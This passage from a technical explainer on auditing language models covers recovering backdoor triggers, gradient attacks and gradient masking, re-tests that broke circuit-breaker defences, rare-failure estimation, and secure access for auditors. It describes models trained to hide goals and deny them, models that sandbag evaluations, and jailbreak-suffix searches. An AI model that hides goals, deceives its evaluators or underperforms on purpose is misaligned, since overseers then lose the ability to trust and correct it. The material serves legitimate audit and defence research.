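| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Planted trigger | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |

The two best teams mostly relied on comparing embeddings. All five models came from the same original, and a quarter of each model's poisoned training data contained that model's own trigger. The embeddings of a trigger's tokens had therefore changed more in its own model than in the other four. TML used this to reduce the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models, and 480 for Model 1. With 62 candidates, there are about 9 × 10⁸ possible five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for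 the full vocabulary. Random search could then find a good suffix without gradients.

Mitka used similar comparisons, then ordered the candidate tokens by measuring how differently the models represented each sequence. For Model 5, only four fragments stood out, but together they suggested an English phrase. Mitka guessed the missing pieces, helped by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable, and recovered the whole trigger except its last character. Mitka also found Model 4's trigger exactly.

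Gradients helped TML on Models 1 and 4, which tended to refuse in nearly the same words. The team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely, kept the best 1,024, and searched among them at random. The suffix for Model 4 scored −7.1, so it caused more harmful replies than the planted trigger, although they shared no tokens.

TML's suffix exposed a real failure and was found with gradients, but it would not have shown that someone had planted a backdoor. Zou and colleagues found universal suffixes for Llama 2 without a backdoor, so TML's suffix may have exploited an ordinary weakness. Every model in the competition had a backdoor, so the contest did not test whether a method can tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

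The team Cod used gradients the most. It kept its five best suffixes, mixed and altered them, and improved them with GCG. It could not compute gradients through the safety score, so it optimised the suffixes to make harmful replies more likely. The GCG step produced the largest improvements, but the method failed on Model 5. Only TML and Mitka scored below −1.3 on that model.

Black-box search would have been very unlikely to find the longer triggers. TML reported that random search over the full vocabulary was very inefficient, even with a score for every attempt. But the embedding comparison also required several closely related models, which Rando and colleagues say auditors are unlikely to have in practice. *ToxScreen* (2026), a newer benchmark for recovering triggers, does not give the auditor a clean model for comparison, because its developers consider it unrealistic to assume that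 auditors would have one.

### Reconstructing triggers from memorised data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs neither a second model nor a guess about the hidden behaviour. It makes use of models' tendency to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally open a conversation, and collect what it generates. A poisoned model often reproduces pieces of its poisoning data, sometimes with the trigger.
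2. Pick out suspicious strings from this text.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts, and measure how it changes the model's output and its attention, which controls how much each token influences the others.
4. Rank the strings by how much they behave like triggers.

A prompt such as "Write a poem about joy" has many plausible replies, so the entropy of the output is high. If a trigger makes the model give one fixed reply instead, the entropy drops sharply, whereas a glitch token usually raises it. The model's attention to the trigger is also almost independent of the rest of the prompt. The scanner can measure both effects, so it doesn't need to know the fixed reply in advance.

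Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner uses forward passes and no gradients, but it needs the model's files, so an auditor with only black-box access could not run it.

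The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. When the trigger instead made models write insecure code that varied between prompts, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models. Microsoft warns that it may also miss other kinds of backdoor, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

A trigger based on meaning is even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt to see whether the trigger would leak. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. An auditor would have had little reason to notice it among the other 511.

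### Hidden goals and deliberate underperformance

A hidden goal may have no trigger. A model that secretly favours one country could show this in its answers to ordinary questions, but it is hard for the auditor to know which ones to ask. Gradient search is poorly suited to this stage because it needs a loss, and the auditor cannot write one without some suspicion of what the goal is.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent could investigate such models. In each of 56 language models, they planted one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The agent had to identify the behaviour using whichever set of tools the researchers gave it.

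The most effective tools had other language models write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. This requires only black-box access, so these successes did not depend on gradient-optimised inputs. Varied prompts can reveal an unexpected pattern that the agent can then pursue, even if it began with no idea what to look for.

How the researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how hard the model was to audit. Models that learned the behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the audits harder. A tool's success on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be weak evidence that it will work on another, and real hidden goals might arise differently.

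*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute had one team prepare a set of models, some of which hid part of their ability, and another team try to identify which ones did. The second team could not do this reliably. Black-box tests failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models convincingly.

Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration did restore the hidden ability, though this used gradients to change the weights rather than to find an input. Some honest models also improved after fine-tuning, possibly because they learned, for example, how to format their answers, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. Fine-tuning was therefore better at showing what a model could do than at showing whether it had been hiding that ability.

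The exercise involved only ten models and one auditing team, which could not repeat the test once it knew the answers, so the results do not provide reliable detection rates. Other methods later looked promising, including *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and *fuzzing*, which adds random noise inside the model. The researchers tried these only after learning which models were sandbagging, and they caution that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have won the game.

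## What can an auditor conclude when a gradient attack fails?

A gradient attack may fail because the model does not have the weakness the auditor is looking for. It may also fail because the gradient was useless, the loss rewarded the wrong thing, the search stopped too soon or the code had a bug. An auditor can check for most of these problems. But even a search that passes every check does not give a probability that the model is free of the weakness, and for some planted weaknesses there may be no practical test.

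### A gradient that rounds to zero

Gradient masking can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a classifier computes a raw score, or *logit*, for "cat" and another for "dog", and converts them into probabilities:

p(dog) = exp(z_dog) / ( exp(z_cat) + exp(z_dog) )

For one picture, the "cat" logit is 120 higher than the "dog" logit, so the probability of "dog" is about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability of "dog" as zero and the probability of "cat" as exactly 1.

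An auditor now runs PGD to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p(cat). The loss has slope −p(dog) in the "cat" logit and +p(dog) in the "dog" logit, and the computer stores both as zero. The pixels affect the loss only through the logits, so the gradient is zero for every pixel, and PGD leaves the picture at its starting point no matter how many steps it takes.

The auditor can fix this by lowering the margin, z_cat − z_dog, instead. Its slopes are +1 and −1 whatever the size of the lead. Suppose that the margin is a linear function of the picture's 150,528 brightness values, and that each value raises or lowers it by 0.03 per unit. With ε = 8/255, one signed step lowers the margin by

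8/255 × 0.03 × 150,528 ≈ 142

The margin falls from 120 to −22 and the answer changes to "dog". The failing picture was always within the limit, but the first attack could not have found it.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same problem in real classifiers for voting data. Two of the networks often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and the attack's gradients were zero. Limited arithmetic precision caused this, not a deliberate defence. A modified version of AutoAttack's ratio loss solved the problem. The original version uses the third-highest score, which a two-class model does not have.

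Developers often *quantise* a language model, which means rounding its numbers to a few possible values to save memory. This can also mask the model's gradients. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that a rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a heavily quantised model can seem to resist gradient attacks. Attackers get round this by building the attack on a full-precision copy and then using it on the quantised model.

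### Defences that relied on masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits that the defences' inventors had set. The table shows the percentage accuracy that some of the defended classifiers kept in the inventors' tests and under the new attacks.

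| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Inventors' tests | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Rounding | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Rounding | 80 | 30 |
| Image transformations | Rounding and randomness | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 33 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | Very long calculation | 46 | 9 |

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A change to 0.67 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding when they ran the model forwards, but replaced its steps with smooth ramps when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but good enough to guide a search over many steps. They used a similar substitution for PixelDefend, which puts each picture through a long cleaning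 process before classifying it.

Randomised defences need a different remedy, because each gradient reflects only one random choice. The attack averages the gradient over several random choices at every step. The inventors of the resizing defence had called an attack on a larger range of random choices "computationally impossible".

Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which did not use the encoding, kept 47% accuracy under attack, compared with 30% for the network that combined the two. The combined network was trained against a weak attack that could not work around the encoding, so it did not learn to resist a strong one.

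Two of the nine defences, both of which train the model on adversarial images, did not mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not push the robustness of either one below the level its inventors had claimed.

### Signs that an attack is not working

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an auditor suspect the attack:

- A single step succeeds more often than many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
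- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much the picture can change.
- Random sampling within the limit, with 100,000 or more tries, finds failures that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger limit does not raise the success rate.

A search that worked well would produce none of these. For example, an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should always succeed, because it could replace the whole image with one from another class. Some results in earlier sections fit the list. Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on most of the MNIST models, and a larger limit did not help the attack on Phi-3.5-Vision. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking, so passing all five checks does not prove that the gradients are useful.

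These signs are harder to interpret for text. PAIR and template attacks often beat GCG, but this may be because a search over discrete tokens can do badly even when the gradient is accurate. The auditor should distrust a failed GCG run whether the gradient or the search is at fault. To check whether the search is the problem, the auditor can allow more steps or a longer suffix, or optimise a soft prompt instead.

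The attack may also have failed because of a fault in the software. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last image of the search, even when that image did not fool the model and an earlier one did. An auditor can fix this by testing every image the search produces and flagging any run in which an earlier image fooled the model but the returned one did not.

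An auditor can also check the attack by running it on a case where some input is known to make the model fail, as Carlini and colleagues did with their GPT-2 puzzles. When testing a defence, the auditor can run the attack on the same model without the defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

### The circuit-breaker tests

Circuit breaking is the best-documented case of a language-model defence that looked much stronger in its first tests than in later ones. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes how it trains a model to change its activations on harmful text. The loss is the cosine similarity between the new activations and the original ones, or zero if that is negative:

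loss = max( 0, (new · original) / (‖new‖ ‖original‖) )

For instance, if the original activations are (3, 1), the loss is zero at (−1, 3) because the two vectors are at right angles. A second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

The first tests included GCG and an attack on the embeddings. The table shows their success rates in per cent.

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | Embeddings, before | Embeddings, after |
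|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.7 | 11.2 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.5 | 2.5 | 80.4 | 9.6 |

The embedding attack's low success rates should have raised suspicion, because an attacker who can feed a model any vectors has almost as much freedom as one who can change a picture without limit. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated the attack with a different optimiser and starting point, and judged many of the replies the model gave during the search. Their attack succeeded in 100% of cases on both models.

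Judging more replies gives an attack more chances to succeed, so the better search may not account for the whole increase. The original paper also calls attacks on embeddings unrealistically strong. Even so, the new result showed that the first evaluation had used a poor version of its strongest attack, and this was a reason to doubt the evaluation's other results.

Attacks on the prompt confirmed the doubt. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a short re-test, found the defence moderately vulnerable when the attack aimed for replies with openings other than the usual agreeable one, and highly vulnerable when the attack used an objective based on the model's activations, even if the prompt had to read fluently. Geisler and colleagues raised GCG's success rate on the defended Llama 3 from 2% to 23% by rewarding any harmful reply. In a related experiment, their attack used a fixed opening chosen to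 suit the model and succeeded in 14% of cases. The reinforcement learning attack by Nasr and colleagues later reached 100%.

Gradient masking cannot explain the gap between 2% and 23%, because both attacks used the same kind of gradient on the same model. Geisler and colleagues attribute the gap to the objective. They call a loss *consistent* if a better value always means a stronger attack. A loss that targets a fixed opening is not consistent. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can find a prompt that does not make the model fail. The auditor would see the loss fall steadily and have no reason to suspect the gradient.

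The defence itself may also make this kind of mistake more likely. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) warns that circuit breaking can shift or disguise a model's activations without making the harmful text much less likely. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that target related defences by searching for a harmful reply and normal-looking activations at the same time. It argues that no claim of safety is credible without testing against such *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker redesigns to counter the particular defence.

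The re-test also found that the refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%. The original paper had reported a rise from 2.2% to 6.2% on a different set. A model that refused everything would resist every attack, so a low attack success rate means little unless the auditor also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### What random tests can show

Random testing has an advantage that a failed search lacks, because it puts a limit on how often the model fails. If each test has the same probability p of showing a failure, independently of the others, the probability of n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

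(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

An auditor who draws 10,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's real traffic and sees no failures can put the failure rate below about 0.03%. If the chatbot receives a million prompts a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures a day. The limit applies only to prompts from the same source, and someone trying to make the model fail will not choose prompts at random.

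A standard GCG run evaluates 256,000 suffixes, but if none succeeds, the auditor cannot use the rule of three to conclude that the model's failure rate is below 3 in 256,000. That rule assumes independent samples, and each suffix differs by a single token from one that an earlier step chose. If the attack optimizes the wrong loss, the whole run may search a part of the space where no suffix makes the model fail.

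The formula does apply to the attack's own success rate. If GCG fails on all of 200 randomly chosen requests, its success rate on requests of that kind is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only the version of GCG that was tested. Testing far more requests would have measured the 2% success rate on the circuit-broken Llama 3 more precisely, but it would not have predicted the success of later attacks any better.

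### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Random tests cannot measure very rare failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a sample with no failures looks the same whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They tried to estimate such probabilities from a model's weights. Their harmless stand-in for a failure was a small language model choosing one particular token after reading random text of a certain kind, such as English words or Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

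The best methods used *importance sampling*. The auditor draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure common, then corrects for having done so. If p is the original distribution,

P(failure) = average, over inputs x drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) if x fails and 0 if it does not

Suppose a model fails exactly when the prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million contains it. The auditor puts the word in half of the test prompts and weights each failure by 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. The average over all the test prompts is then 0.000001, which is the model's true failure rate.

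Wu and Hilton used gradients to choose the sampling distribution q. One method sampled tokens more often if the gradient indicated they would make the target output more likely, and worked better on the smaller models. The other moved from input to input with token swaps like GCG's, and worked better on the larger ones. Both were more accurate than random sampling. But if they find no failing inputs, the estimate is zero, so importance sampling fails in the same cases as an ordinary attack.

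*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of a failure without needing an input that causes one. It records the model's last activations on random inputs, splits each set into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 recordings give over four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. In these tests, it was less accurate than importance sampling. Its possible advantage is clearest for a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating hashes as random gives each one a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

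The combinations are realistic only if the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that they often are not, which tends to make the method overestimate rare events. Its own estimator breaks the probability into steps. If an input has a one in ten chance of passing each of eight steps after passing the one before, its chance of passing all eight is 10⁻⁸.

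Wu and Hilton's models had at most four layers and produced a single token. Real failures usually involve long replies, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a failure with probability μ appears about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) reduce the computation needed by pausing partly written replies and devoting more computation to those whose activations suggest that a failure is coming. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on both small and large models.

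*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each test prompt produces the behaviour, even when the behaviour is unlikely to appear in a single reply. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability, p, among a much larger number of prompts. The method assumes that log(−log p) falls linearly as the logarithm of the number of prompts rises.

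Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method extrapolates by shrinking it by another third for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast is therefore 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

In tests of dangerous chemical and biological requests, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The forecasts extended at most a thousandfold and assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, so they do not cover an attacker who adapts.

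Jones and colleagues also explain that an auditor might want forecasts as well as optimised attacks because an optimiser can miss a behaviour or find one that is too rare to matter in practice. Small risks also add up across many prompts. If a million prompts each have a one in a million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

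Some failures may be impossible to find even with the weights and a very large budget. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly.

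Their first result covers black-box access to any classifier. If secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security assumes, someone who can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one but does not have the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ.

The white-box result is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model, those that learn from random features of the data and networks with a single hidden layer. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even given the full model and the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored version from a clean one. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard, including problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many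 dimensions) that modern cryptography also relies on.

This limit also applies to gradient attacks because they are efficient algorithms. If a gradient attack tended to succeed on backdoored models and fail on clean ones, an auditor could use it to tell them apart, which the proof rules out. The attack must do about equally well on both, so a failed attack gives the auditor no evidence about whether the model has the backdoor.

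Goldwasser and colleagues also consider a training method that always produces perfectly robust classifiers. They conclude that if someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these classifiers, no efficient test could distinguish the result from a robust classifier, even though every input would have an adversarial version close to it.

They did not prove that such backdoors exist for large language models trained in the usual way. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that one common method cannot produce them. If the rule that decides which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, the attacker's training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that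 is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. With the easier rule, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they used more examples. With the cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

This helps a defender who has collected examples of the trigger, for instance after an incident. An auditor whose search has found nothing has no examples to learn from. Kaneko says that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the backdoor into the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers.

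The customer could instead check how the company trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest the company could prove that it ran the agreed method with random numbers supplied by the customer. This would take much more computation than the training alone, and it would not work if the customer also relied on the company to design the method.

### What to report after a failed attack

Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How much such a failure is worth depends on how hard the auditor tried, which readers can judge only from the details. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame slow progress on robustness partly on a neglect of rigorous, standardised evaluation. Athalye and colleagues ask for claims specific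 enough to test, with the attacker's access and the limit on changes stated exactly. A report of a failed attack should therefore include:

- the version of the model, the filters around it, and the access the auditor had
- what the attack could change, such as 20 suffix tokens or each pixel by 8/255
- the loss, the target text and the way the auditor judged success
- the number of steps and restarts, the total computation, and whether the loss was still falling at the end
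- the results of the checks for a broken attack, including a run on a model that is known to fail
- any changes the auditor made to the attack to counter the model's defences
- the number of test cases, how the auditor chose them, and the result for each
- how often the model refused harmless requests

Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, since an attack is no less of a threat if it takes ten seconds instead of one. An auditor who has only a week may still have to set such a limit, and should then say that the result applies only to attacks within that limit.

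The auditor should also check the judge that scores the replies. Nasr and colleagues found that the models usually used as judges can be fooled, so they checked their successful attacks by hand. After a failed attack, the auditor should read a sample of the replies that the judge marked as safe, because a judge that misses unsafe replies makes a model look more robust than it is.

For the shop's chatbot that must never mention bananas, the central finding might read: "With white-box access, we ran GCG for 500 steps on each of 200 randomly chosen customer questions, using a 20-token suffix and a fixed target sentence about bananas. It never succeeded, so the success rate of this attack on such questions is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. It succeeded on 180 of the same questions when we removed the shop's instructions. A soft prompt succeeded on all 200 with the instructions in place, so the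 model can still produce the sentence. We did not try other targets or attacks that use several messages."

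## How can auditors get gradients without taking the weights?

A gradient attack uses the model's weights, but the auditor can run it on the developer's machines without holding a copy of them. In 2024, Casper and colleagues proposed that developers protect such access with a mixture of technical, physical and legal safeguards. The options include an interface that runs the auditor's code beside the model, a mock model for testing the code first, a secure room at the developer's offices, and a hardware enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot look into.

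### What the interface has to do

An ordinary customer interface takes in text and returns text. To support GCG, the developer's system has to compute the loss for a target that the auditor chooses, run a backward pass to the one-hot vectors, score 512 new suffixes, and repeat this 500 times. Soft prompts also require it to accept vectors in place of tokens, and attacks on activations require it to let the auditor alter the activations of a middle layer.

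The auditor also needs to be free to write the loss. Geisler and colleagues, for example, found failures in the circuit-broken Llama 3 with a loss that rewards any harmful reply. An auditor limited to the standard loss, which rewards a fixed agreeable opening, would have missed most of them.

Software that serves customers normally runs only forward passes. A backward pass needs more memory because the computer has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass. Developers already have software that runs backward passes for training, but someone has to adapt it for outsiders. A fine-tuning service is not a substitute, because it computes gradients for the weights, usually with the developer's own loss, and does not give them to the customer.

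Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for outside evaluators in their January 2026 taxonomy. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Only AL3 includes gradients. They suggest AL3 when a model is far more capable than earlier ones, when the decision to release it depends on the evaluation results, or when privacy-preserving tools can support white-box methods.

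### What gradients give away

The simplest interface would send each gradient to the auditor, who would choose the next input on their own computer. But gradients contain information about the weights. For the two-pixel classifier, the picture (0.8, 0.4) had a gradient of (6, −3) and a score of 1.6. From that single query, anyone can work out that the score is 6x₁ − 3x₂ − 2 for every picture where the activation is above zero, though they can't work out the separate weights.

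A large language model gives away far less per query, but a GCG run makes many queries. At each suffix position i, the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector is

one-hot gradient = E × gᵢ

where E is the embedding table and gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 2 7B. Each one-hot gradient is then a list of 32,000 numbers, but these lists can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. A standard run produces 500 × 20 = 10,000 of them. That is probably enough to work out the length of the embeddings and to reconstruct the embedding table, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns. The table makes up about 2% of the model's weights.

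Grey-box access has a similar problem. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

The auditor's code can instead run on the developer's machines, so that the gradients never leave them. If the interface returns only the final 20-token suffix and the 500 losses, each run releases at most 299 bits through the suffix and 16,000 bits through the losses, at 32 bits per loss. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights contains 112 billion bits, so even code written to smuggle out the weights would need almost seven million runs.

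That limit holds whatever the code does, as long as the code has no network connection and cannot send signals another way, such as through its running time. But the limit doesn't protect small secrets, because each run can return about two kilobytes, enough for a description of the model's architecture or 2,000 characters of a chatbot's hidden instructions. So the developer still has reason to read the code before running it and to keep a record of what it did.

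### Testing the code on a mock model

Strict limits on output make an attack hard to debug. If the interface returns only "0 successes out of 200", the auditor cannot tell whether the model withstood the attack or the code had a bug. The checks described earlier for detecting a broken attack need more detailed output.

Auditors can do less of their work on the real model by first developing the attack on a mock model. The mock accepts the same commands but contains random or public weights, so auditors can watch every step, print every gradient and fix mistakes without exposing the real weights. The developer can then approve the finished code and run it on the real model. If the mock is an open model known to fail under attack, auditors can also check that their attack is able to succeed on at least one model.

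The developer has to decide how closely the mock should resemble the real model. An exact replica of the layers would reveal the architecture, but code that runs on a generic mock might break on the real system. A mock also cannot show which settings the real model will need. Tuning improved GCG considerably in *Claudini*, and an auditor who gets only one run on the real model cannot tune the attack this way. The interface should therefore allow many runs and return at least the loss at each step and the results of the checks.

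### Secure rooms

An auditor at the developer's offices can use the developer's own research tools, which may already compute gradients. The developer does not have to build a new interface, and the auditor can look into an odd result the same day.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an embedded assessment as one in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing. The paper argues that on-site access with physical controls can protect sensitive systems better than remote access can.

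Because nobody can memorise the weights, the main risk with a room is that visitors may learn how the developer trains its models, sometimes by accident. The paper suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off site, vetting them, and making them wait before they join a competitor. The January taxonomy adds review rooms, escorts, and temporary accounts that expire automatically.

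A room protects the developer better than it protects the auditor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too, such as unreleased test questions. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) likewise looks for safeguards that protect both evaluators and the developer's model data. The attack itself may also be secret, as the UK AI Security Institute's was in Che and colleagues' experiment. An auditor who runs an attack on the developer's computers reveals it to the developer, who can then train against it.

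### Hardware enclaves

An enclave can keep both sides' secrets. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built one for standard safety tests. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and test data.
2. The enclave starts from a published software image. A secure chip signs a fingerprint of that software, together with a fresh encryption key.
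3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and data.
4. The enclave runs the code and releases a single overall result.
5. It signs the result together with fingerprints of the model and the audit, and publishes this record. Users can later check that the model they are using is the one that the auditor tested.

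An auditor working through an interface usually has to trust that the developer has connected it to the right model. The last step solves this problem, which the other arrangements leave open.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the system on an ordinary processor, without a graphics chip (GPU). It handled 1.84 tokens a second, about 110 times slower than the 202 a second on a GPU outside an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 with the enclave, 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. The paper gives the difference as 21.7 times, but this figure matches its price for the same kind of processor with no enclave.

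Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU. Without the enclave, the same number of processor cores produced 2.04 tokens a second, only slightly faster than with it. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished version on a suitable GPU might cost as little as five times the normal amount.

Their prototype ran only forward passes. If a gradient attack slowed down by the same factor, a ten-minute GCG run would take about 18 hours. To save memory, the prototype also used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to four bits, and heavy rounding can mask gradients. An auditor would want the full-precision model, which needs about four times as much memory for its weights, plus memory for the backward pass.

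It is unclear whether enclaves can handle the largest models. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) reports that newer hardware, such as Nvidia's H100 chip, can run a model entirely inside the protected area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls this impractical for large models because of limited memory and lost speed. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that an enclave could not yet span several GPUs. At 16 bits per weight, the weights of a trillion-weight model would fill 25 chips of 80 gigabytes each, and a backward pass would need more memory.

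Enclaves can also leak. *Agentic Witnessing* lists attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use, and everyone involved has to trust the company that made the hardware. For now, enclaves seem realistic for running gradient attacks on small models, while a room or a monitored interface is more practical for the largest ones.

### Developers' objections

Theft of the weights is the most serious risk but the easiest to limit, since none of these arrangements gives the auditor a copy. Reverse engineering is harder to rule out. Running the attack where the model is hosted and limiting the output that leaves the system removes most of the danger, and confidentiality agreements discourage the rest. Charnock and colleagues also warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Apollo Research, however, regards working with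 several developers as a strength, since outside evaluators can build up expertise in one place and spread its cost.

By the formula used earlier, a standard GCG run on a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, if the input and output total 25 tokens. A chip that performs 400 TFLOP per second would need about nine hours, so attacks on 200 requests would take around 1,800 chip-hours, a small expense for a company that trains such models. Longer prompts would raise the total in proportion.

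Staff time is probably the larger burden. Someone has to build the interface, review code and answer questions, and the people who know how may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms so that the two sides don't negotiate each audit from scratch.

The attacks themselves could also leak. Anyone who sees a working suffix can copy it, and a universal suffix works on many requests. Charnock and colleagues list ways of bypassing safeguards among the information that could help attackers if it leaked. The risk is real for a closed model because an auditor with gradients may find strings that outsiders would be very unlikely to find. A developer could keep the suffixes secret by having the interface return only success rates, but then the auditor could not read the replies to check the judge, which Nasr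 and colleagues found necessary. A better compromise may be to let the auditor inspect the successful attacks on site and publish only measurements.

Some people who want better audits also object that access shows what an auditor was able to try but is not itself evidence about the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

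Two results from earlier sections support her. Liu and Yang's AI agent recovered planted relationships without the weights, and the first evaluation of circuit breaking was done with full access but used a poor version of its strongest attack. An audit report that mentions "white-box access" without giving losses, step counts or controls deserves little extra trust. But expertise cannot replace gradients that the developer withholds, so her argument justifies asking more of auditors without reducing their access.

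### What evaluators asked for in 2026

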